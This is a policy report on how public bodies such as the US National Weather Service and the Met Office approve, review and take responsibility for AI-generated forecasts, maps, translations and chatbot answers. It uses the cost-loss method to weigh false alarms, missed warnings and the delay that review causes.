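# Releasing AI-generated public information: evidence, expert approval and accountability

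## What AI-generated public information is and what releasing it means

AI-generated public information is official information worded wholly or partly by an AI model. Weather services use AI models to draft forecasts and translate warnings, and other public bodies use them to answer questions about tax, benefits and safety. Any such service is a generated service. It is released when citizens can first see or use its output as information from a public body. A sign-off is a recorded decision by a named, qualified person that something may be released.

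### The Idaho wind map

On Saturday 3 January 2026 the Missoula, Montana, office of the US National Weather Service (NWS) posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. According to Mellen's Washington Post report, *'Whata Bod'*, the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, escaping the larger gusts. Neither place exists, and several other labels had spelling or geographical errors. The NWS confirmed that the office had used generative AI, but said the AI had made only the base map, the background on which the office displayed its forecast. The US Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines generative AI as models that emulate the structure of their input data to produce new text, images, video or sound. Mellen reports no error in the wind figures, but the faulty labels left readers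 in Camas Prairie with no sure way of telling which figure applied at home.

Outside observers spotted the names, according to press reports collected in *Incident 1332*, a page in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures. The Missoula office deleted the post on Monday, the same day the Post contacted officials about it. A spokeswoman said the office had "quickly corrected" the map and blamed "illegible city names", but the names were legible and belonged to towns that don't exist. The replacement also looked AI-generated, with fewer mistakes, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*. In November 2025, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had also posted a faulty map, a wind map with misspelled towns and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in the corner.

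The National Weather Service (NWS) told reporters that AI is uncommon in its public-facing content and that no rule prohibits it. Its *Social Media* (2023) directive had already set out roles and responsibilities for what its offices post. John Sokich, who retired in 2025 after 45 years at the agency, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products and test them rigorously before they become operational. He thought the missing label was "just an oversight". It may have been, but a process designed for products could also miss a background map made for a single post, because staff may not think of the map as a product that needs testing. The US Department of Defense has an instruction aimed at this gap. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the instruction, the department's components should have a plan for staff to oversee and approve generative AI output before they use the technology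 to produce information for the public.

Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen he did not think anyone would use generative AI for a high-impact event. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that nine months later, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore as a Category 3 storm, an Alabama county emergency manager published a graphic made with a chatbot. The graphic showed where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, and it was wrong. Bittle heard this second-hand from Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who had heard it from a meteorologist. Myers said the manager had wanted local people to focus on the risk in their county. Bittle adds that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but experts believe many already do. An agency's ban is therefore weak evidence that it releases no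 AI-generated information.

### What public bodies generate

Forecast text is the product with the longest history of automation. The Met Office, the British weather service, delivers nearly 300 text-based products and services, and drafting them takes people skilled at interpreting atmospheric and ocean data. Its best-known text is the Shipping Forecast, which covers 31 sea areas in a fixed vocabulary and strict format.

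Translated warnings start from a forecaster's text. The model adds no meteorology, so the danger is that the translation changes an instruction or the degree of urgency. The NWS runs a translation programme like this. Chatbots, such as the British government's GOV.UK Chat, answer individual questions from official guidance. Nobody can list those questions beforehand, and two people with the same problem may get different answers because they phrase it differently. Graphics include maps, safety posters and social media cards. They also contain words, as the Missoula office found, and a forecaster checking the wind speeds may not think to check the place names.

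### How the models write, and two ways they go wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Given an input, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train it further to follow instructions. The output is very often right because a true continuation is very often a likely one. But the basic procedure doesn't check facts, such as whether a town exists. Unless developers add such a check, the model can give a plausible name for a town that doesn't exist.

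Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to tie a chatbot to official sources. When a citizen types a question, a search program looks through a store of approved pages for the passages that match it best. The system then gives the model those passages, the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The model writes the answer, often with links to the pages. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The search may return the page for the wrong benefit or last year's rates, and even with the right page, the model can still add a condition or leave one out.

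Invention, which engineers usually call hallucination, means adding something the source does not support, and omission means leaving out something the reader needed. Invention gets more publicity because readers can sometimes see it, while an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice.

Language models make up numerical values when they write forecast discussions, the technical commentaries in which NWS forecasters explain their reasoning. *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,732 expert-written discussions to test, among other things, how faithfully a model's text follows the weather data in its input. Further training raised a small model's faithfulness score from 0.881 to 0.940 on discussions from two offices it had not seen before, and its score for professional style from 0.318 to 0.619. The two scales are not comparable, but the style result matters to anyone reviewing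 drafts because a model can learn to write so much like a forecaster that its prose gives little sign of a wrong number.

For omission there is a useful experiment by the Met Office and Amazon Web Services. Steele, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *The promising potential of vision language models*, turned each day's hourly weather data into short videos and trained a model that takes video as input to write Shipping Forecast text from them. They then compared its words with those that Met Office forecasters had issued, using two measures:

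precision = matching words ÷ (matching words + extra words)

recall = matching words ÷ (matching words + missing words)

Suppose the forecaster wrote "moderate or rough, occasionally very rough" and the model produced "moderate or rough". All three of the model's words match, so precision is 100%. Three of the forecaster's six words are missing, so recall is 50%. The skipper of a small boat might have stayed in harbour because of those missing words. In the actual experiment, the model's descriptions of the sea state had a precision of 89% and a recall of 44%, so they left out more than half of what the forecaster had written. A second model, which worked from a text summary of the data, had lower precision (78%) but much higher recall (73%).

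The comparison demanded exact words, so these figures count harmless differences in phrasing as errors. They don't measure the rate of dangerous error, meaning error that could lead a reader who relies on the output to serious physical, legal or financial harm. The forecasters' text used for comparison is also imperfect. The Met Office's *Smarter forecasts, safer seas* reports that the agency's sea-state forecasts were exactly right 75% of the time in 2024. The Met Office called the work with Amazon non-operational and said it had no plans to generate the Shipping Forecast this way.

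### The older generators, and what an expert could inspect

Computers were writing public weather forecasts long before language models. FoG (Forecast Generator), which used explicit rules to write in English and French, entered regular use in Canada in 1991–92. *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System* (Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues, 1994) reports that it produced 40% of the country's operational marine forecasts by 1994.

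*Bilingual Generation of Weather Forecasts in an Operations Environment* (Bourbeau, Carcagno and colleagues, 1990) describes the steps in producing a forecast with FoG. A forecaster first applied their judgement by correcting the weather chart on a workstation, adjusting fronts and pressure systems for newer data or for errors in the simulation. FoG then sampled the chart at chosen points every three hours, which gave nine values for a 24-hour forecast, too many to put into words. It identified anything that called for a weather warning before smoothing the data, so that smoothing could not remove a gale. It then reduced the rest to the few changes worth mentioning, grouped areas with similar weather, arranged the content into sentences and produced the text in both languages from one shared structure. *Using natural-language processing to produce weather forecasts* (Goldberg, Driedger and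 Kittredge, 1994) places the system within a wider effort by weather services to work out where human forecasters still add value.

The rules for choosing words were just as explicit. Forecasters tended to keep "strengthen" for high winds and to use "increase" more generally, so the developers set a wind speed as the cutoff between the two. They had planned to include some stylistic variety but eventually removed it all, partly because individual forecasters had firm preferences. An expert could read such rules before release and know which word would appear at which wind speed.

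FoG's developers also left out rare sentences that needed deep meteorological reasoning, such as "winds higher in fjords", and later came under pressure to restore some of that information because it mattered to safety at sea. They knew what was missing, though, because they had chosen to omit it. The rules needed constant upkeep as forecasters changed their usage, and local offices ended up with their own variants. FoG fell out of use in 1995, according to Arria, a company that makes text-generation software, but the rule-based approach continued. *SCRIBE marine*, by Marcoux, Mclean and colleagues, describes a later Canadian rule-based system whose developers brought it into line with the weather service's marine operating procedures in 2003.

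SumTime-Mousam, a British system of the early 2000s, wrote marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Forecasters could correct the weather data before the system ran and edit its draft afterwards. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) reports that individual forecasters attached different meanings to the same words. The system therefore used consistent rules and avoided words that people understood differently. An evaluation suggested that forecast users preferred its texts to human ones, in part because the words were better chosen. So a human draft is not automatically the safe option, and wording that experts can inspect in advance helps the reader as well as the person who must approve it.

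Experts cannot inspect a language model in the same way, because there is no list of its possible sentences to read, and a small change in the input can change the phrasing. They can still check its output, restrict what it can produce, or study how the whole service behaves.

### Three kinds of approval

- Message approval means that an expert checks each output before the public sees it. The Met Office has a prototype that drafts the complete Shipping Forecast from weather-model data; forecasters would add to the draft and refine it before issuing it. At present they start from the previous forecast, which is always six hours old.
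- Wording approval means that experts approve templates or stored sentences in advance, and the system only selects and fills them. In *Evaluation of NMT-Assisted Grammar Transfer for a Multi-Language Configurable Data-to-Text System* (2025), machine translation carries the grammar settings of a rule-based generator into a new language, a person reviews the result once, and the generator then writes without anyone checking each text. The trial used basketball statistics. A weather service could treat a stock of warning sentences in the same way, though it would still have to make sure that the system picks the right sentence and puts the right county in it.
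- System approval means that experts approve the service on test evidence, and its outputs then go out unread. A rule-based generator that the Met Office tried out with Arria comes close. Sripada, Burnett and colleagues (2014), in *A Case Study*, report that it wrote nearly 15,000 local forecasts in less than a minute. Met Office experts assessed its texts for almost two years, long enough to see every season, before it went onto a public test site in December 2013.

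The Met Office was still collecting opinions on its test site, and only 35 people had answered its questionnaire by early March 2014, but the forecasts there had already been released because anyone could read them and plan a day around them. A label such as "beta" or "experimental" is useful because it helps readers judge how much to rely on a text, but the text is still public.

### What a sign-off has to settle

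Approval involves three questions, and the person who can answer one may have no standing to answer the others.

Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a text is true, complete and current, such as a meteorologist for a wind forecast or a benefits specialist for a page on housing benefit. Subject knowledge may not be enough, however. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that people who have not been trained in what to double-check, including place names, will not realise they are making a mistake.

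Whether a service is fit for release depends on all its outputs together, including those nobody will check before they go out. One correct map is weak evidence that the next will be correct. If a generator writes 15,000 texts in a run and one in a thousand contains a dangerous error, about 15 such texts go out each time, and a reviewer who reads 20 samples will probably see none of them. Fitness also depends on things that no single text reveals, such as what the service does when its data feed fails and whether its warnings, even if accurate, reach people before the flood.

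Every generated service needs an accountable owner, a named official who answers for it regardless of who built it or reviewed its output. After the Idaho map, a spokeswoman explained that "a local office used AI", which identified a place and a tool but not a responsible person. The owner needs the authority to take down a bad output as well as the duty to explain it, and must be reachable whenever the service is running. The Missoula map went up on a Saturday and stayed up until Monday.

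## Working out what a wrong or late message costs

Every generated service will make some errors, so the people who sign it off need to know how badly each kind of error would affect its readers. They can use a simple method that meteorologists use to work out when a forecast justifies taking precautions. It quantifies how much worse a missed danger is than a needless alarm. With one addition, it also shows when a human check is worth the time.

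### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower can protect her crop from frost at a cost C. If she leaves it unprotected and frost comes, she loses L. The forecast puts the chance of frost at p. If she protects the crop, she pays C whatever the weather does. If she doesn't, she loses L with probability p, which comes to p × L on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

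C ÷ L is the cost-loss ratio. If protection costs 10 and the crop is worth 200, the ratio is 5%, and she should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above that. At a 10% chance, doing nothing costs 20 on average, while protection costs 10. At a 2% chance, doing nothing costs 4 on average, so she should not pay for protection.

The rule justifies many false alarms. If she covers the crop on 100 nights when the chance of frost is 6%, the covering will be unnecessary on about 94 of them, but she will spend 1,000 to avoid losses of about 1,200.

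In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson uses the model to explore how the benefit of a forecast varies between users, and warns that the model has obvious limitations. This variation is awkward for a public body because it sends everyone the same message. Sheltering from a tornado takes almost no effort for someone who can walk down to a basement, but a great deal for a hospital that has to move patients. No single threshold suits both, so whoever sets one is also deciding whose burden matters most.

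The rule also minimises the average cost over many decisions, but a low average can still include a disastrous loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) looks at the worst total losses as well as the expected loss. A public body that would find one catastrophic failure harder to bear than the same harm spread over many years has reason to warn at a lower probability than C ÷ L.

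### Why a miss and a false alarm should not count equally

The same numbers can be used to score a service's errors. A false alarm costs the grower 10, which she didn't need to spend. A missed warning costs her 190, because she loses 200 when she could have prevented the loss by spending 10. One miss is therefore as bad as 19 false alarms. In general, a miss should be weighted L − C and a false alarm C.

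Imagine testing three services on 1,000 cases, 50 of which involve a real danger:

| Service | Missed dangers | False alarms | Accuracy | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 97.0% | 2,100 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 93.8% | 980 |
| Always reports "no danger" | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 9,500 |

Service B makes twice as many errors as service A but costs its readers less than half as much. The third service is useless but more accurate than B, because most days there is nothing to warn about. Anyone who approves a warning service on accuracy alone could easily pick the wrong one.

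### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

A false alarm costs more than the 10 counted so far if it makes people less likely to act on the next warning. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith point out that the standard rule specifies how people should respond, which may not be how they do respond. They add a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. If a danger has a 50% chance of occurring and the costs are the same as before, the average cost is 100 with no warning, 10 with a warning that everyone follows, and 55 with a warning that only half the public follows.

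To test whether false alarms lower compliance, researchers have compared places with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. For US tornado warnings, the ratio is about 75%. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, summarise a 2009 study by the economists Simmons and Sutter, who analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes in the continental United States between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher ratio, with other factors such as the storm's strength held constant. An increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. However, Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they were warned.

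For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings in 2008–2010. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting, and the association with taking shelter was stronger. But people's impression of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did. About 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings had been false.

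Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and women and people over 65 were overrepresented. The county ratio had only one value per place, so the main result rests on 17 places rather than 804 independent people. Trainor and colleagues also urge significant caution.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado alerts. The study used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched each person's postcode to the county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years. That ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on an alert. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely notice the false ones and also respond to the real ones.

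Both surveys found that the public has little idea of the actual false-alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues' respondents put it at 39% on average, but it was nearly 90% in their counties. The surveys' findings differ on whether the actual ratio affects behaviour anyway. Lim and colleagues had many more respondents, but about 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false, and few lived anywhere with a low ratio, so the effect of a lower ratio is harder to detect. Their respondents were also recalling events from longer ago.

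Newer work from Japan has not settled the matter. Kotani and colleagues studied 127 municipalities in the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where the false alarm ratio was higher, but no such pattern for missed events. However, they knew the ratios only by prefecture, and there were only four prefectures, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, had municipal data and 997 respondents in Kyushu. Like the American researchers, they found no significant link between the actual ratio and the ratio people believed to be true. But people who believed it was high were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of Lim and colleagues' result. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a survey of 419 people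 in Chiba Prefecture after a 2023 storm, found no significant effect either way.

Experiments are valuable here because places differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle the question. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. When the researchers added nine false alarms, so that 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were wrong, participants became moderately less likely to follow the advice.

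Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants started with 500 points that an extreme season could wipe out, saw a forecast, and stated how many points they would spend on protection. One group received accurate forecasts, a second received forecasts with many false alarms, and a third received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. When a warning came in the tenth season, the accurate group offered 330 points on average and the false alarm group 305. The missed alarm group offered 349, so a history of misses made people more careful. The probability stated in the forecast affected offers much more than the group's history of false or missed alarms did.

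The second group had seen about three more false alarms than the first and offered about 8% less, or roughly 2.5% less for each extra false alarm. Nobody in the experiment was in danger, and offering points is a poor substitute for leaving home at night. But if compliance fell at the same rate, and one real event followed, each false alarm in the earlier example would cost roughly 15 instead of 10. A miss would still be about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

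The exchange rate between false alarms and missed tornadoes matters because reducing one often increases the other. Lim and colleagues note that false alarm ratios for US tornado warnings have fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes detected in advance and the warning time. Simmons still sees merit in reducing false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. At 13 false alarms to one missed tornado, avoiding a dozen false alarms would not make up for one extra miss.

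Almost all this research concerns warnings that forecasters had good reason to issue. An AI model can also generate a warning that has no basis, and the public may judge that more harshly. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, and 35% described a warning that was unjustified, mistaken or a lie.

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the dam-failure siren in Carnation, Washington, went off falsely eight times in four years. The first time, a crew working on the system triggered it by accident, and people trying to escape jammed the roads out of town. The mayor still drives to the evacuation site when the siren sounds, but says nobody else comes. This is only one town, but a service that invents alerts is more like a faulty siren than a cautious forecaster, so its owner should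 assume each false alarm does more harm than the tornado research suggests.

### When a check is worth the delay

A reviewer can stop a dangerous error from reaching the public, but everyone waits while the reviewer reads. To compare the two, let

- q be the chance that a draft contains a dangerous error,
- r be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects,
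- H be the harm such an error does if it goes out,
- K be the harm the delay does.

Without a review, the average harm is q × H. With a review, some errors still get through, which costs q × (1 − r) × H, and the delay adds K. Subtracting one from the other shows that reviewing each message pays when

q × r × H > K

The table applies this to two products, and all its inputs are illustrative. A harm score of 100 means that a tornado warning has failed its readers completely.

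| | Tornado warning | Five-day outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the danger arrives | 10 minutes | 5 days |
| Time the review takes | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chance of a dangerous error (q) | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Harm of the error (H) | 100 | 20 |
| Harm of the delay (K) | 20 | 0.05 |
| Harm the review prevents (q × r × H) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Does the review pay? | No | Yes |

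For the tornado warning, each minute of delay does 5 units of harm because people have less time to reach shelter. Review does 25 times as much harm as it prevents, and it would be worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the drafts contained a dangerous error. Even if the estimate of K were ten times too high, the answer would be the same. An error in the outlook does less harm because readers will see several newer forecasts before the weather arrives, but half an hour's delay does almost none. Review of the outlook is therefore worthwhile as long as more than about 0.3% of drafts are dangerously wrong.

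A shorter check may be worthwhile where a full one is not. Suppose a forecaster spends 30 seconds checking the place, the time and the instruction, and finds half of the dangerous errors. The harm from delay falls to 2.5, and the check is worthwhile if more than 5% of drafts are dangerous. Drafts in a new language or from a newly installed model might well exceed that rate at first.

K should reflect the worst day, because severe storms tend to produce several warnings at once. If five drafts arrive together and one bilingual forecaster spends four minutes on each, the last is ready after 20 minutes. If people had only ten minutes' notice, the tornado would arrive before then. The American Meteorological Society's *Best Practices for the Dissemination of Weather Warnings to the Public* (2018) advises organisations that relay NWS warnings to have enough computing capacity to send them all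 within two minutes of receipt, even at peak times. A four-minute review would take twice that long, although the statement covers equipment rather than review and was due to run only until January 2023 unless the society issued a new one.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors under this kind of pressure, so a catch rate measured during a quiet period could overstate what review achieves in an outbreak. Later sections cover how to measure the catch rate.

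This is a reason not to have an expert read every message at the last minute, when delay does the most harm. It doesn't justify releasing a tornado warning that no expert has had any part in. An expert can do the same work months earlier by approving the sentences a warning may contain.

### The cost of issuing nothing

Holding back a generated service also harms the people who would have used it, though officials who doubt the service may decide that this is the safe choice. A record of the service's errors never includes this harm.

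In 1987 a violent tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, a small town where many people spoke only Spanish. Yoksoulian (2026), in *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*, reports that it injured or killed 151 of the 183 residents. The only Spanish-language radio station broadcast a literal translation of the NWS warning, which Yoksoulian says failed because the word "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. Spanish has several words for warning people, so the translation presumably failed to convey the urgency of the English term.

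We can't tell from those figures how many people a better translation would have saved, but the case does show that when an agency issues nothing, people may rely on an unchecked substitute. The NWS had no Spanish text to offer, so somebody at a radio station had to produce one, and no forecaster checked it. Today, people without an official translation might ask a relative or paste the English into a phone. The harm from withholding a service is therefore the harm people suffer when they use a substitute.

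If N is that harm, releasing the service unreviewed is better than releasing nothing when q × H is less than N. Suppose Spanish speakers with no official warning suffer a harm of only 60 on the tornado scale, because some of them still hear about the danger in time. If 1% of translations contain a dangerous error with a harm of 100, the average harm from releasing them is 1. This is a weak test, because even a poor translation service would pass it. The agency should also compare the service with its other options, such as approving a few Spanish sentences in advance. Hand translation is often too slow to be one of those options. Yoksoulian reports that bilingual forecasters took up to an hour to translate a single product.

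For a benefits chatbot, N may be close to zero because the official guidance is already online and a citizen with an unusual case can phone. Another month of testing would only cause future users some inconvenience, so there is much less reason to accept dangerous errors in order to release the chatbot sooner.

### A severity scale, with a limit for each class

A service's errors need sorting before anybody counts them. Three classes are enough for most purposes:

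- A harmless error leaves the reader's decision unchanged, such as a clumsy phrase or a misspelling that nobody could misunderstand.
- A misleading error wastes the reader's time or money, or sends them to check something they should not have needed to check.
- A dangerous error could do serious harm to a reader who relies on it.

The class depends on what the reader would do next, which is hard to judge from how bad the text looks. Naming the wrong town is misleading at most on a map of light winds, but may be dangerous in a tornado warning. A warning that leaves out the instruction to take shelter can be dangerous even if every word in it is correct.

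In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) separates three kinds of weather answer: those that deny there is an official alert or a hazard, those that mention the alert but play it down, and those that deal with the wrong hazard. He counts only the denials as false reassurance, which is measured in a later section. Judged by harm, the other two can be just as serious. For example, tornado advice sends people to the lowest floor of a building, which is the worst place to be in a flash flood.

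Each class then needs its own maximum error rate. The owner first decides how much average harm per message to accept from that class, then divides it by the harm that one error does:

maximum error rate = accepted harm per message ÷ harm per error

Take the grower's figures again, with 190 for a dangerous error and 10 for a misleading one, and add 1 for a harmless one because sloppy text costs a little trust. If the owner accepts an average harm of 0.1 per message from each class, the limits are:

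| Class | Harm per error | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 10% |
| Misleading | 10 | 1% |
| Dangerous | 190 | about 0.05%, or 1 message in 1,900 |

The service has to meet all three limits. A single limit on the total would allow a service with very few minor errors to make dangerous ones up to that limit.

The same method works for benefits. In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot how long she has to challenge a decision that cost her £3,000. The chatbot tells her three months, but the deadline is one month. She waits six weeks and loses the money, so the error is dangerous even though the rest of the answer is correct and polite. A misleading error, such as telling her to attach a form she did not need, would have lost her an afternoon, worth perhaps £30. An owner who accepts an average harm of £1.50 per answer from each class of error would allow dangerous errors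 in 0.05% of answers and misleading ones in 5%.

How much harm to accept is a judgement about other people's losses, and no formula can supply it. The accountable owner should set the limit before seeing any test results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one the service has already met. One reasonable starting point is the harm citizens suffer from the present arrangements, such as wrong answers from a telephone helpline, and the limit should be no higher than that.

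A maximum rate of dangerous errors does not limit their total number, so the owner of a service that writes thousands of texts in a run also needs to limit how many reach the public each day or month.

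## Choosing what the expert approves: each message, the wording in advance or the whole system

One weather office may need different kinds of approval for different texts. By the calculation in the previous section, a four-minute review does more harm than good for a tornado warning but is well worth doing for a five-day outlook. The NWS translation programme is a good example for comparing the three kinds of approval because it uses them all, sometimes within a single text: experts approve each message, the wording in advance or the whole system.

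### Message approval: the San Juan pilot

The NWS office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, has translated weather products into Spanish for more than three decades. In 2021 it asked for help with hurricane products, according to Bozeman (2024), in *How the NWS is Training Artificial Intelligence to Address Language Accessibility Gaps*. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, describe what followed. The agency tried a Google translation model, then chose LILT, an AI translation company, for a nine-month pilot on three products of the National Hurricane Center. LILT's model learned from pairs of English and Spanish texts from the 2017–2020 hurricane seasons. A product then went through these steps:

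1. The National Hurricane Center issued the product in English, and NWS software reformatted the text and uploaded it to LILT.
2. LILT's model drafted a Spanish translation.
3. A bilingual forecaster corrected the draft. After each correction, the model reworked the rest of the sentence to fit.
4. Secondary reviewers refined the text and marked each sentence as reviewed.
5. The translation returned to the NWS, where forecasters had one hour to read and edit it.
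6. The system formatted the product and released it automatically.

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues do not explain what happened if no forecaster looked at the text during that hour. If an unread text goes out when time runs out, then on busy nights the agency will be relying on approval of the whole system while believing that a forecaster approved each message. If the text waits, Spanish speakers get nothing until someone is free to read it. Either rule may be right for a particular product, but the accountable owner should choose it, and the log should show which texts a forecaster approved and which nobody opened.

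The pilot cut the forecasters' translation times sharply:

| Product | Before LILT | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory on a tropical cyclone | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |

LILT also tracked the model's word prediction accuracy, which measures how closely its suggested words match the forecaster's edited text. Accuracy rose from an estimated 65% before the model had adapted to weather text to 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. At 99%, the forecaster changes roughly one word in a hundred.

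That score measures editing effort, so it treats harmless and dangerous errors alike. In a 400-word advisory, 1% is four words. All four might be clumsy phrasing, or one might be the hurricane's direction. The score also depends on the reviewer's attention. If a tired forecaster overlooks a wrong word, it stays in the final text and counts as a correct prediction, which raises the score.

LILT does not calculate the score for translations that go out without a human editor. Later accounts of the programme can obscure this. Yoksoulian quotes Trujillo-Falcón as saying that the AI system completes a translation in 5 to 7 minutes, with accuracy scores above 95%. In the study, a forecaster needs those 5 to 7 minutes with the AI's help, and the scores describe drafts that a forecaster then corrected. The study tested translation with human review, so the quotation does not justify releasing translations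 without it.

The time saved only helps an office that has a bilingual forecaster on shift. Suppose an office issues 12 warnings in an hour and translates each into five languages. If each translation takes five minutes to review, each language needs one reviewer for the full hour, so the office needs five reviewers.

### Wording approval: sentences in store

Much of the time saved in San Juan came from sentences that nobody had to translate again. Once reviewers had approved a sentence, LILT stored it with its translation. When the identical English sentence came up again, the system inserted the stored Spanish instead of generating a new translation, and the forecaster could concentrate on the rest. This is wording approval, and it works well for weather because forecasters often reuse sentences.

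However, the match has to be exact, so "Lows in the upper 40s" does not match "Lows in the upper 50s". LILT's staff therefore wrote about 200 practice sentences with variable days, temperatures, rainfall and winds, and trained the model on them. This training makes the model more likely to translate the pattern correctly but does not guarantee it, whereas a template does because the words around the blank never change.

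Stored translations protect a whole message only if they cover every sentence in it. Suppose a warning has ten sentences, and each has a 95% chance of being stored, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are stored is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about four warnings in ten would contain at least one sentence whose translation no person had seen. If each sentence had a 99% chance of being stored, about one warning in ten would contain such a sentence.

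A mistake in a stored sentence recurs every time the system uses it. LILT's linguists reviewed about 44,000 sentences from San Juan's archive and removed more than 9,000 instances of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar faults, or about one for every five sentences. Many came from small human errors or from changes in the office's preferences over the years. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues do not say how many could have misled a reader, but an experienced team produced the archive, so an agency should not assume that its own is fit to reuse.

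An expert's approval may also be valid only for the readers that expert knows. San Juan's forecasters had always translated "thunderstorm" as "tronada", which was correct in Puerto Rico. When the NWS asked bilingual staff with other backgrounds, it found that Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise the word, so it might have meant nothing to many people in Miami. The national model now uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta". The record of approval should therefore include the region and product for which the expert checked the sentence.

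### System approval: the automatic route

For urgent warnings, the NWS skips the forecaster's edit because, according to Bozeman's slides, a translated tornado warning is no use if the translation takes 15 minutes. When an office issues a warning in English, a script on its computers automatically extracts the text and sends it to LILT, whose software inserts stored sentences where they match and generates the rest. The script then restores the usual layout, applies some automatic text rules, adds a disclaimer, posts the translation on a separate NWS website and emails it to a list that includes emergency managers.

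The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* page describes three steps: an office issues a product in English, AI translates it, and the translation becomes available in near real time. None of these steps involves a person reading the translation before release. The process takes about one minute, according to MeriTalk, which cites a January 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). If people have ten minutes to reach shelter, the automatic route uses about a tenth of that time, while San Juan's 5 to 7 minutes would use at least half.

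Bozeman lists some of the errors staff found while training the models. The Chinese model translated "tornado warning" as "torpedo warning" before it had enough training. The Spanish model occasionally translated "watch", the NWS term for conditions in which a hazard is possible, as "reloj", a wristwatch. Readers would probably notice these errors. They would be less likely to notice that the Chinese model also translated "waterspout" as "tornado", because the result makes sense.

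A good record in Spanish is weak evidence that a system translates well into Samoan, so each language needs its own system approval. GAO counted five languages at the end of 2025: Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 offices now deliver warnings in up to 12 languages. NWS officials told GAO that the initial training for a new language takes about three months. Software scores each translation, and a later section examines the scoring methods.

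The automatic route still depends on people. At set times of year, professional translators and bilingual meteorologists review a selection of texts covering different seasons, hazards and regions, and their corrections go back into the model. Readers can also give a translation a thumbs-down, which sends it to a human reviewer. This helps later readers, but others may already have acted on the error.

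### What GAO found, and the argument over human review

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weather Safety* (2026) that the NWS had not documented measurable performance goals for the translation project, the resources the project needs or the challenges it faces. The NWS also had not updated its plan for the longer term. GAO recommended a new plan with goals tied to dates, and the NWS's parent agency agreed.

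GAO was reviewing how the whole project was managed, so the missing goals may not be about accuracy. But the automatic route is the part of the programme that most needs an accuracy goal. Without a limit to compare test results with, staff may know that the translations are improving but have no way to decide whether they are good enough to release unread.

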